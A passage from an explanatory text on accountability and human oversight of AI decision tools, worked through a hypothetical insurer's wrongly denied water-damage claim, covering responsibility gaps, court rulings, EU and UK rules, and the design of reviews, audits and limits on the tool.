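A person is answerable for a decision if others can reasonably demand her reasons for it and she is able to give them. She is to blame if she acted wrongly and has no good excuse. She is liable if the law requires her to pay. The three often go together, as when a careless driver explains himself to the police, admits fault and compensates the cyclist he hit. In the kitchen claim they come apart:

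| Party | What it can explain | Share of the blame | Does it owe the customer money? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | Why she confirmed the denial, but not why the tool proposed it | Small, because the report takes six minutes to read | No |
| Supervisor | Why handlers get two minutes a claim | Larger, if she knew what they would skip | No |
| Provider | Perhaps what it changed in the model | Considerable, if it had promised notice of changes | Normally not, as it has no contract with the customer |
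| Board | Why it approved the tool | Depends on what directors asked and what managers told them | No |
| Insurer, as a company | Whatever these people can piece together | Philosophers disagree about whether a company can be to blame | Yes |

Financial responsibility is the easiest part to settle because the policy is a contract. If the pipe burst, the insurer owes the repair cost, even if nobody was careless and nobody understands the tool.

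The reasons for a decision are harder to supply, and lacking them can cost an insurer money. Under English law, an insurer that takes unreasonably long to pay a valid claim may owe damages for the delay. It can defend itself by showing that it had reasonable grounds for disputing the claim. A recommendation that nobody can explain is a poor ground when the claim file contained a report that contradicted it.

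### Whether anyone is responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He started from the common view that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires some ability to predict what will happen. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave and the operator uses it accordingly, so a harmful fault usually traces back to one of them. But a machine that learns from data may follow rules that no programmer wrote, and those rules may change while people are using it. Since neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict its behaviour, Matthias concluded that blaming either would be unjust, and that society must either give up such machines or accept harms for which nobody is responsible.

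His argument works best for a single output. Nobody could have predicted that the tool would misjudge this kitchen. But the head of claims could predict that about 500 of every 10,000 recommendations would be wrong, and she had some say in how much time handlers spent looking for errors. A restaurant owner who never cleans is to blame when a customer falls ill, even if he could not have predicted which one.

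The insurer's tool also differs from the machines Matthias had in mind because people at the provider decided to replace the model; it did not change by itself. The remaining responsibility gap covers only harm that nobody had reason to expect, even as an overall rate. That might include harm during the first cold spell after the insurer adopts the tool, but not during the second.

In *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp argue that there is no responsibility gap, because harm from an autonomous machine is either a blameless accident or the indirect fault of someone who designed, built or regulated it badly. They think the real danger is a machine whose risks nobody has reduced to an acceptable level.

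Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci think the debate has concentrated too much on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), they distinguish four things that can go missing:

| Gap | What is missing | In the kitchen claim |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who can fairly take the blame | The handler met her target, and the old model had passed its tests |
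| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to others | The handler cannot tell the customer what the denial was based on |
| Public accountability | An organisation that can explain itself to a court, a regulator or the public | The insurer has no reasons to give the ombudsman |
| Active responsibility | People who know they should prevent the harm and are able to | The head of data watches the tool, the supervisor watches the handlers, and nobody watches both |

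The last of these matters most for risk management because it exists before anyone comes to harm. Assigning an owner does not necessarily close it, since people with clearly assigned responsibilities may still lack the awareness, knowledge or means to carry them out (Sattlegger and Bharosa, 2024). *Embedding ethical AI risks in public sector risk management practice* draws on a survey and interviews with risk professionals in Dutch public bodies to examine whether the three lines of risk management could help with the ethical risks of AI. The model was useful for dividing up the work, but less so for handling risks that emerge only after an organisation has adopted a system.

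### Many hands, and the nearest pair

The insurer would have some of these difficulties without any AI. The political theorist Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 paper on public officials. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to look at what each person contributed and what excuses she had, and he rejected blaming whoever is at the top or everybody equally.

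That approach gives fairly clear results for the insurer. The handler could have caught this error by spending six more minutes on the file, but she could not have done that for every claim. At eight minutes per file instead of two, the insurer would need about nine handlers instead of two or three, and only managers can hire them. The handler was the last person who could have stopped this denial, but at the insurer, only the people who set staffing and time limits could have prevented hundreds like it.

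Blame often falls on someone or something other than those responsible. In a 1996 paper on accountability and computers, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people would use the computer as a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish found the opposite tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, a person with little control over an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and so protect the system's reputation. Elish's examples include the Three Mile Island operators and the pilots of Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected.

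The best-documented failures of AI and similar software in offices fit her idea less well. Patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who approved the denials, and Deloitte repaid part of its own fee. Outsiders generally pursue the organisation because it has the money and the public knows its name. A crumple zone is more likely to form inside the organisation, where outsiders cannot see it. The insurer's file on the kitchen claim will show one handler's name and a single click, and a manager's simplest entry would be "handler error, retrained". Retraining one handler would leave the department making about 540 wrong decisions a month.

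### The choice to use an opaque tool

A common reply is that the insurer chose the tool knowing that nobody could explain its recommendations. The insurer also wrote the working rules and keeps whatever money the tool saves. Wood and Rebera add that using an opaque system may be negligent if users can foresee that its unpredictability will lead to danger. On this view, opacity is a reason to take more care and does not excuse the insurer.

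The reply is convincing about who should compensate the customer but less helpful about blame, because choosing an opaque tool can be reasonable. If careful tests showed that the tool made fewer mistakes than the handlers, and the insurer monitored it afterwards, the directors can defend their choice even though some customers lost out. They would still have no good reason to give this customer for denying her claim, which is what she asked about.

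The insurer also did not choose the new model. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a February discussion among industry experts, in a group run by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), about how little control firms may have over suppliers' updates, which often come at short notice. But the insurer did choose a contract that allowed such updates, and it could have tested for them.

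### A chatbot's promise

Courts and regulators have mostly held the organisation that uses the AI responsible. In the best-known ruling, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong answer. Jake Moffatt had asked the chatbot about bereavement fares after his grandmother died in November 2022. It told him he could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even after travelling, but linked to a page that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights for C$1,630.36, and Air Canada refused his refund claim.

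Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, said the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. He held that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website. He found that the airline owed its customer, Moffatt, a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the website against another. Rivers awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

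The ruling is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims tribunal whose decisions do not bind courts, Air Canada sent an employee to argue the case, and the airline never produced the contract terms it relied on. But the reasoning is ordinary, and another court would probably reach the same result on the same facts. No person had reviewed the chatbot's answer. The outcome would presumably have been the same if an employee had approved every answer without reading it, because the test was whether the airline had taken reasonable care. Having an employee compare the answers with the airline's policy would have been some evidence of care, and might also have caught the mistake.

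### When a score counts as the decision

European data protection law depends more directly on whether a person is involved in the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right has exceptions, such as when the decision is necessary for a contract, but the person affected can then demand human intervention and contest the result. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee confirm each decision.

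In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made it much harder for companies to avoid responsibility for a decision by dividing the work between them. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving a low score for her from SCHUFA, a credit reference agency. SCHUFA said that it had only calculated the score and that the bank had made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led to a refusal. The judges also saw that SCHUFA's argument would leave a responsibility gap, because the bank did not know how the score had been calculated and SCHUFA would not owe the woman an explanation.

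The insurer's handlers follow the tool's recommendation on 96.6% of claims, but that figure alone is weak evidence that they draw strongly on it, because careful handlers would also usually agree with a tool that is right 95% of the time. A court would learn more from the two-minute limit and the unopened reports. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture is not enough, and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision. The handler has the authority, but the insurer gives her little time to use it. A court might still distinguish the insurer from SCHUFA, because the insurer uses the tool for its own decisions and does not sell the scores.

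The judgment does not bind British courts because it came after Brexit, but Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has a similar effect. It treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Under either law, adding a nominal reviewer should not take a decision outside these rules, though meaningful review can.

### The right to an explanation

A second case from the Court of Justice concerned what the company has to tell the customer. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a woman a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet had not given her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. A second court, which had to enforce that ruling, asked the Court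 of Justice what Dun & Bradstreet had to do in practice.

In case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company that automatically assesses a customer's credit must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her personal data it used and how (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because she could not be expected to understand it. If the company believes the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much she can see. National law cannot impose a blanket exemption for trade secrets.

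The word "actually" creates difficulty for post-hoc explanations, because a list of reasons that does not match how the model reached its output would not satisfy the judgment. The Court suggested a more practical option, telling the customer how much the result would have changed with different data. In the earlier claim with the mistyped policy date, the insurer can enter the correct date, run the tool again and report that the score falls from 0.60 to 0.20, below the level for denial. The insurer can do this without understanding the model, but it needs the same version of the model, and the method is clumsier for photographs and letters than for dates and amounts.

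The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) ties this duty to decisions covered by Article 22, so a nominal reviewer does not remove it, though a reviewer who really makes the decision might. The customer could then lose her right to an explanation of the tool's logic even though the tool still influenced the outcome. She would at least have a person who can give reasons.

### How the AI Act divides the duties

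The EU's AI Act splits duties between provider and deployer, mainly for systems it classes as high-risk. Once those rules apply, the provider has to manage risks in the design, document the system, build in automatic logging, write instructions for use and monitor the system after selling it. Article 14 also requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. The deployer has to follow the instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If the deployer has reason to think the system presents a serious risk, it must tell the provider and suspend use. A deployer that substantially modifies a high-risk system, or sells it under its own name, takes on the provider's duties as well.

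The high-risk list includes credit scoring and the pricing of life and health insurance, but not household claims, so the insurer's tool probably falls outside it. Adding a nominal reviewer does not exempt a listed system from the high-risk rules, because the Act counts recommendations as AI outputs and allows exemptions only in narrow cases, such as a preparatory task that does not materially influence the decision. For most kinds of listed system, a person affected by a decision that relied on the system can also demand an explanation of its role, even if an employee made the final choice.

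These rules divide the work of preventing harm but barely address compensation. The EU's revised product liability law, adopted in 2024, makes producers of defective software liable for injuries and damaged property, though not for purely financial losses such as an unpaid insurance claim.

### Directors in Delaware

Boards have oversight duties too, though these mostly protect the company and its shareholders. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose Court of Chancery set out the main rule in the 1996 *Caremark* case. Directors can be personally liable if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore the problems reported through it. Shareholders have to show bad faith, so they rarely win. Courts are also reluctant to apply the rule to bad business decisions that broke no law.

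In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a case to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The directors pointed out that the company had complied with various food safety regulations. The court replied that this compliance did not show that the board had its own system for monitoring food safety, the most important risk the company faced.

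A nominal reviewer is most likely to help in this area of law. If the insurer were a Delaware company, its directors could point to a quarterly report that listed human review of every claim. The report would be reasonable evidence that they had not utterly failed to monitor safety, even though it would be poor evidence of safety itself. Their position would worsen if a manager told them that the review added 40 mistakes a month and they did nothing. Directors therefore have a slight incentive not to find out about such mistakes. *Marchand* reduces that incentive where the risk is central to the business, as wrongly denied claims are for an insurer. Any damages would usually go to the company, so the customer with the ruined kitchen would get nothing.

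### Named managers in Britain

Britain assigns responsibility to individuals. Under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime, which has applied to insurers since 2018, every senior manager has a written statement of her responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in her area, a regulator can penalise her if it shows that she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. This reduces the problem of many hands, because the firm has to allocate responsibility before anything goes wrong.

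It is less clear how much a senior manager has to know about an AI tool. Tom Mutton of the Bank of England told a committee of the UK Parliament about a survey the Bank ran with the FCA, in which only 34% of management felt they fully understood the complexities of the models they used. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, Parliament's Treasury Committee asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on the level of assurance it expects from senior managers when AI causes harm.

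The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) followed on 19 October, with examples of good and poor practice but no new rules. According to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, good practice includes senior managers taking reasonable steps to understand and reduce AI risks in their areas, and seeking expert help when they need it. Human oversight should be meaningful, not a box-ticking exercise. Some firms had introduced AI tools before deciding who was in charge of them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability.

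Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) advises firms to be ready to say who oversees each model day to day and who is ultimately accountable for using it. Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, complained that the publication did little to clarify what the regulator expects. His complaint is fair, because a manager told that oversight should be meaningful still does not know whether a 30% catch rate is good enough. She can reasonably infer that a folder of sign-offs would be a weak defence if she had never asked what the reviewers were able to check. The early American ruling in the Cigna case supports this inference.

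### Accountability without a person in every decision

Some regulators now doubt that having a person involved in each decision is the right safeguard. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026), a May article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates the work of financial regulators, thought it more important to retain overall accountability.

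The two institutions' later publications are more cautious. In *Agents of change*, a speech to a central banking conference on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, Breeden (2026), said that firms probably could not have a person approve everything an agent does, and that regulators may need more sophisticated frameworks for governance and accountability. Seers (2026), writing for Reuters, saw a possible change of approach after years of the Bank insisting that existing frameworks were sufficient.

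Breeden was talking about agents that trade or make payments by themselves, often faster than anyone could approve each step. She contrasted these with agents that only recommend a purchase and leave a person to complete it, which is how shoppers and merchants have mostly used agents so far. Her argument therefore does not show that the insurer can do without its handlers. The FSB (2026) also kept a role for human review in the 12 sound practices it proposed for financial institutions in June. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists accountability frameworks and human oversight among them.

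The insurer's figures give the May view some support. Its handlers check every claim and still make the results slightly worse, and no handler can see that from her own cases. A head of claims who had to answer for the monthly total would have a strong reason to measure it. But she would have to answer only for harm that somebody discovers, and if a customer gives up after a wrong denial, nobody will discover it unless the insurer looks for such cases. Overall accountability can replace a poor check on every claim only if the accountable person receives reliable figures and can act on them.

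### An owner who can stop the tool

COSO's guidance on generative AI says that each system should have a named owner with the authority to change it, and the insurer's register gives the head of claims authority to suspend the tool. But she may have little authority in practice if suspending the tool delays thousands of claims and the finance director has to approve the overtime. She needs to be able to suspend the tool before explaining why. She also needs the 24 trained handlers who can take over, and a rule agreed in advance about what triggers a suspension, so that she does not have to argue for one during a cold spell.

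She should also have authority over the causes of the errors. If someone else sets the number of handlers and the time for each claim, she will be a moral crumple zone, answering for decisions she did not make.

### Records that show what happened

An investigator should be able to reconstruct the kitchen decision without relying on anyone's memory. For each claim, the insurer could keep:

- the documents the tool received, and when each one arrived
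- the version of the model, its settings and any written instructions to it
- the recommendation and explanation that the handler saw
- which documents she opened, how long she spent and what she decided
- the time limit and staffing in force that day

The insurer needs to store the recommendation itself, because some language models give different answers to the same question. The handler's time limit is easy to leave out, but recording it protects her. A record that she didn't open a report makes her look careless unless it also shows that she was working under a two-minute limit, for which the person who set it is responsible. Monitoring staff in this much detail can be oppressive, so the insurer should decide in advance who may see the records and for what purpose.

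Customers in England and Wales generally have six years to sue for breach of contract, so the AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs would be far too short for the insurer. Over six years, the insurer would accumulate about 720,000 claim records. Complete records let it show what information the tool and the handler had, and rerun the claim with one fact changed.

### Rights against the provider

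The insurer cannot keep most of these records without the provider's help. At the June meeting of the same industry group, members discussed auditable records of decisions, the limited transparency of outside providers and the fact that models can change independently of the systems around them, according to the Bank of England. Advance notice of changes, a fixed version and the right to an outside audit would deal with part of this. To answer for past decisions, the insurer needs some further terms:

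- The provider keeps retired versions in working order for six years, or deposits copies with a third party.
- It answers questions from customers, courts and regulators within a set time, and gives trade secrets directly to the authority if necessary.
- It tells the insurer promptly about serious faults that other customers report.
- It says whether it trains the model on the insurer's confirmed decisions.

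The insurer will also want compensation if a bad update causes losses. It could not fairly recover the £3,800 for the kitchen, because it owed that money from the start. Its loss is the cost of finding and correcting the mistakes. After a bad month, deciding all 10,000 claims again at 20 minutes each would take more than 3,300 hours. With good records, the insurer could start with the water damage claims that the new version had recommended denying.

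Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) summarises the FCA's position that firms cannot outsource responsibility to algorithms or technology vendors. A contract can make the provider share the cost, but the insurer still has to answer to the customer and the regulator. A small insurer may lack the bargaining power to get cost-sharing terms from a large provider. It can look for another supplier, or limit the tool to tasks where the insurer can justify the result from the file alone, such as checking whether a receipt is missing.

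## Designing human oversight that can work

Good records and a strong contract help the insurer explain a wrong denial afterwards, but preventing one depends largely on the handler who sees the recommendation. European law will soon set requirements for people in that role, at least for some uses of AI.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the rule on human oversight of high-risk systems, aims to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider can build oversight measures into the system, tell the deployer which measures to put in place, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

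- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs of trouble
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely

An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices.

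The insurer's tool is probably not on the list, but the insurer could still adopt the same standard, which is not very demanding. Article 14 concerns what overseers are able to do and sets no minimum catch rate, so an insurer could plausibly comply with a manual, a training course and an override button while its handlers missed 70% of the tool's errors. People can also be aware of automation bias and still fail to resist it, as did the doctors who followed planted errors after a course on AI. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (Teodorescu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that the whole approach assumes people can oversee algorithmic decisions effectively.

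### Policies that assume too much

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that this assumption is mostly false. Green collected 41 policy documents, including 23 passed or proposed laws. Some of the policies restricted fully automated decisions. Others required that officials be free to depart from an algorithm's advice, and the strictest required "meaningful" human involvement without defining it.

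Green found little evidence that people could do what these policies expected. London police, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overruled algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and many were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score.

Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes a poor tool look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS when sentencing, despite concerns about its errors and biases, partly because judges could overrule it. Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent overrides as a sign of meaningful review. He argues that if officials trust an algorithm only when people keep overruling it, they should improve it or stop using it.

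He would require the agency to explain in writing why the algorithm suits the decision and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the tool. An insurer has no comparable public process, but its board could demand the same evidence. In a month-long trial before launch that affected no actual claims, one group of handlers could decide claims alone and another with the tool's help. The board would then know whether handlers using the tool made better decisions than either the handlers or the tool alone.

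Green's evidence is strong, though he acknowledges exceptions such as the child welfare hotline, whose staff overrode many faulty scores. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism applies much more to the handler's two-minute check than to limits the insurer sets beforehand or audits it carries out later.

### What an overseer needs

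*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) proposes four conditions that a person must meet to reduce an AI system's risks. The handler clearly meets one of them.

| Condition | Meaning | The claims handler |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Yes, she can overrule a denial |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to recognise a risk and how to reduce it | No, the plumber's report stays unopened |
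| Self-control | She can choose an action, carry it out and keep her attention on the task | Doubtful, after 200 similar claims in a day |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Mixed, because her targets reward speed and agreement |

According to Sterz and colleagues, a person who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result, and one who also meets the fourth is an effective overseer. It is therefore hard to blame a handler for errors that her working conditions prevent her from seeing. People seem to sense this difference in their own responsibility. In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less connected to the drone's crash, than those who had one.

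The paperwork for overruling the tool can discourage handlers from doing so. Sterz and colleagues observe that accountability can make overseers more attentive, but can also stop them from overriding an output if they must file a report and expect to have no good explanation. The insurer could remove this bias against overriding by asking handlers for a short reason whether they accept or reject the output. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects the same four conditions to job design and recommends stimulating work and real autonomy, neither of which handlers get from confirming 210 claims a day.

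Gaube and colleagues add that one person rarely has the information or authority to deal with every kind of risk. They divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time overseers, such as the handler, correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers study results over days or weeks and can change the tool, the staffing or the task. The handler can notice that one denial looks wrong, but only someone with the monthly figures can see that denials for water damage have doubled. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts.

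Their framework also breaks the handler's task into smaller questions. Does she have the right information, does she notice it, and does she interpret it correctly? If so, can she act, and is the action practical in the time available? The plumber's report is available to the claims handler but unread, so the first problem is that she doesn't notice the information.

Gaube and colleagues tried a template, based on the framework, in four fields. Filling it in for hiring revealed a risk that two overseers would each leave a problem to the other. This shows that the template can help people plan, but the researchers did not test whether organisations that use it catch more errors.

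### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

The simplest way to keep a recommendation from influencing the handler is to hide it until she has reached her own view. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they accept an answer.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three designs meant to reduce over-reliance on AI in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants chose which ingredient to replace in a meal to reduce its carbohydrates, with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others saw it only if they asked. Taken together, the three designs reduced over-reliance on wrong suggestions more than showing an explanation did. But participants liked the more demanding designs less, and most of the benefit went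 to those who enjoy effortful thinking.

At the insurer, a handler who decides before seeing the recommendation needs time to read the file. Requiring this for every claim would take as many handlers as working without the tool and remove most of the saving. A handler could also type a quick guess just to make the recommendation appear. A quicker version would ask her for one fact found only in the documents, such as the date the plumber thinks the leak began.

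Deciding first can also replace one bias with another, because people who have committed to an answer are slow to accept good advice. The insurer could avoid this by sending disagreements to a colleague who has not yet given an opinion. Suppose handlers working alone are wrong on 8% of claims and the tool on 5%, and their errors are independent. They would disagree on 1,220 of 10,000 claims and make the same mistake on only 40. The colleague would see nearly all the errors, but would have to read more than 50 files each working day. In practice, handlers and the tool would share more than 40 mistakes, because both struggle with difficult claims.

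### Sending only doubtful cases to people

Reading every file is expensive, so many organisations let the tool settle easy cases and send the rest to staff. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) bases the type of oversight on risk. A person takes part in decisions when the risk is medium or high ("human in the loop"), and monitors the system and steps in if something goes wrong when the risk is low ("human on the loop"). This is a sensible first step, but assigning a reviewer to a high-risk decision does not guarantee that the risk will fall.

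A rule for a single claim can take account of both. Let p be the chance that the recommendation is wrong, L the loss from an uncaught error, L' the loss from a wrong override and k the cost of a review. As before, c is the catch rate and f the false-override rate. Without review, the expected loss is pL. With review, it is p(1 − c)L + (1 − p)fL' + k. Review therefore pays when:

pcL > (1 − p)fL' + k

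Suppose a ten-minute review costs £10, catches 60% of the tool's errors and wrongly overrides 2% of its correct recommendations, and that either mistake costs £1,000. If p is the probability that the tool is wrong, the review pays for itself when 600p is greater than 20(1 − p) + 10, or when p is above about 4.8%. The present two-minute review costs £2 but catches only 30% of errors, so with the same false-override rate it pays for itself only when p is above about 6.9%. The tool is wrong on 5% of claims, so on an average claim the two-minute review loses money and the ten-minute review just about pays for itself.

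The benefit is much larger if the insurer can tell difficult claims from routine ones. In an earlier example, the tool was wrong on 2% of 8,000 routine claims and 17% of 2,000 difficult ones. The table shows what a month of ten-minute reviews would achieve for each group, assuming the same catch rate for both.

| | Routine claims | Difficult claims | All claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses prevented | £96,000 | £204,000 | £300,000 |
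| Losses from wrong overrides | £156,800 | £33,200 | £190,000 |
| Cost of reviews | £80,000 | £20,000 | £100,000 |
| Net result | −£140,800 | +£150,800 | +£10,000 |

Reviewing only the difficult claims would take 333 hours a month, the same time handlers now spend reviewing every claim for two minutes. Even if handlers caught only 20% of the errors in difficult claims, as in the earlier example, the reviews would save about £15,000.

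All of this depends on an accurate estimate of p, the chance that the tool is wrong about a claim. Many tools report a confidence score, but the score can be high even when the tool is wrong. If a tool reports a 2% chance of error for a group of claims and is wrong on 10% of them, claims that need review will skip it. The insurer should therefore estimate p from claims that experienced staff have decided without the tool. It also has to keep sampling the claims that skip review to find out whether they have become riskier.

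Conformal prediction, a statistical method, produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95%. If the set contains only one answer, the system acts on it, and if there are several, a person chooses. For a claim, the set would contain "pay", "deny" or both. In research cited by Sterz and colleagues, people working with such sets made more accurate decisions on certain tasks. But the chosen probability is an average across claims, and it is guaranteed only if new claims resemble those used to set up the method. Claims made during a cold spell would differ, and the insurer would then be relying on a probability calculated for ordinary weather.

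### Planting known errors

The routing rule also needs a value for c, which the insurer can measure by giving handlers some recommendations it knows are wrong. Airport security uses a similar test, in which software adds images of weapons to X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them.

The insurer would take old claims whose correct outcome senior staff have established, attach a wrong recommendation and mix them with the day's work. The number it needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For a margin of error e at 95% confidence:

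n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) ÷ e²

c(1 − c) is largest when c is 50%, so the insurer can use 50% before it knows the true rate. For a margin of ten percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.25 ÷ 0.01, or about 96 planted errors. A margin of five points requires about 384. If three handlers split 96 errors, each gets only 32, and the margin for any one person is about 17 points. The results are therefore better suited to judging working conditions than to ranking staff.

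Handlers who know about the test may overrule more often, which would raise their catch rate without improving their judgement. The insurer therefore also has to measure the false-override rate, using claims on which the recommendation is known to be right. Estimating a rate of 2% to within one percentage point takes about 750 such claims.

The choice of planted errors matters as much as their number. Errors planted at random would make handlers look better at catching the tool's mistakes than they are, because the tool's own errors are harder to spot. The best test claims are copies of real mistakes found by the handler who decides 20 claims a day without the tool. That handler decides about 400 claims a month, which at an error rate of 5% would reveal about 20 of the tool's errors, so collecting 96 would take roughly five months.

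Planted errors can also help train handlers. Sterz and colleagues report that training people on a system's errors can help them recognise such errors later, and a handler who learns the next day that she missed a planted error gets feedback her job otherwise rarely provides. Planting errors also makes them more common, which may keep her more alert, so the measured catch rate may be slightly higher than in a month without tests. The insurer should tell staff that tests take place, but not when, and make sure that no test claim leads to a letter or a payment.

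### Limiting what the tool can do

The methods described so far are meant to improve the reviewer's work. An organisation can also restrict the tool so that the reviewer has fewer errors to catch. Asatiani and colleagues call this envelopment, a term from robotics. A robot's work envelope is the space its arm can reach. Factories mark this space on the floor to keep people out, so the robot does not have to be designed to deal with them.

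Researchers studied how the Danish Business Authority, the agency that registers companies and checks their accounts, applied the idea to eight machine-learning projects. In one project, a neural network checked whether documents had a signature. An outside tester gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, which it classified as a signed document. The network had been trained only on documents, so it couldn't sensibly classify anything else. The agency added a filter that rejects images that aren't documents before they reach the network.

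The agency also had data scientists retrain the models at intervals, rather than letting the models keep learning from new cases by themselves. The data scientists discussed the results with caseworkers, who knew how the incoming data had changed. The agency preferred outputs that a person could check. If a company asked why its document had been rejected, the caseworker could look at the page and say that nobody had signed it, without knowing how the network had reached the same conclusion. Caseworkers could change the threshold at which some models raised an alert, or "mute" a model altogether. They muted one model whose output was useless, and the data scientists took it down for retraining.

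The insurer could set similar limits:

- The tool handles only the types of policy that were in its training data.
- It makes no recommendation if a document is missing or illegible.
- It can propose paying a claim or referring it to a handler, but not denying it.
- If water damage claims double within a day, they all go to handlers.

The last limit would help in a cold spell, when each claim looks ordinary and only the number of claims is unusual. Someone had to anticipate that danger to set the limit. The Danish agency added its document filter after the model had made an error with the toy animal, and the insurer will likewise learn from mistakes that it needs some limits.

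The study shows that envelopment is practical, but not how many errors it prevents. It covered one public agency, relied mainly on interviews and did not track long-term results. One of the researchers also held a doctoral position that the agency partly funded. In customer-facing uses, the final limit was always a caseworker who verified the model's suggestion, and the researchers did not measure what share of errors caseworkers caught. They advise organisations to make a serious effort to find an interpretable model before enveloping an opaque one.

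### Auditing results and stopping the tool

The blind check of denied claims can measure errors that nobody noticed at the time, although an audit cannot prevent the mistakes it finds. The auditor could also call some of the customers who did not appeal, since a file may omit the fact that would have changed the decision.

Finding a high error rate is useful only if somebody can act on it. Article 14 includes the ability to stop a system, and Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work. A working button can be almost as useless if nobody is available to decide the 500 claims a day that the system was handling.

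Stopping part of the tool is much easier. Suppose 1,500 of the month's claims involve water damage, about 70 each working day. At 20 minutes each, four handlers could decide them by hand, while all claims would need 24. The Danish caseworkers could mute a model, which shows that the people who first see bad output can have this authority. The insurer could let any two handlers suspend the tool for one type of claim for a day, so that a false alarm would cost a day's overtime. The head of claims would decide on longer suspensions.

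### When there is too much to review

Any of these designs can fail if the amount of work grows and the number of reviewers does not. Software companies have met this problem early because AI can produce code faster than colleagues can read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) is a long-term study of a company with a "2x mandate".

Suppose a team reviews 50 software changes a day and spends half an hour on each. If AI doubles the number of changes, the reviewers can either cut each review to 15 minutes or keep to half an hour and fall behind by 50 changes a day, which would leave 1,000 waiting after 20 working days. A manager who counts finished changes will prefer the shorter reviews, because the team will look more productive even though its checking has got worse.

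The team could instead hold off on new AI work when too many changes are waiting for review, though this gives up some of the speed the company bought AI for. Automated tests can take over the checks that machines do reliably, leaving people to read the changes that affect payments or security. If reviewers find almost nothing wrong with a certain kind of change, the routing rule may justify letting such changes through without human review.

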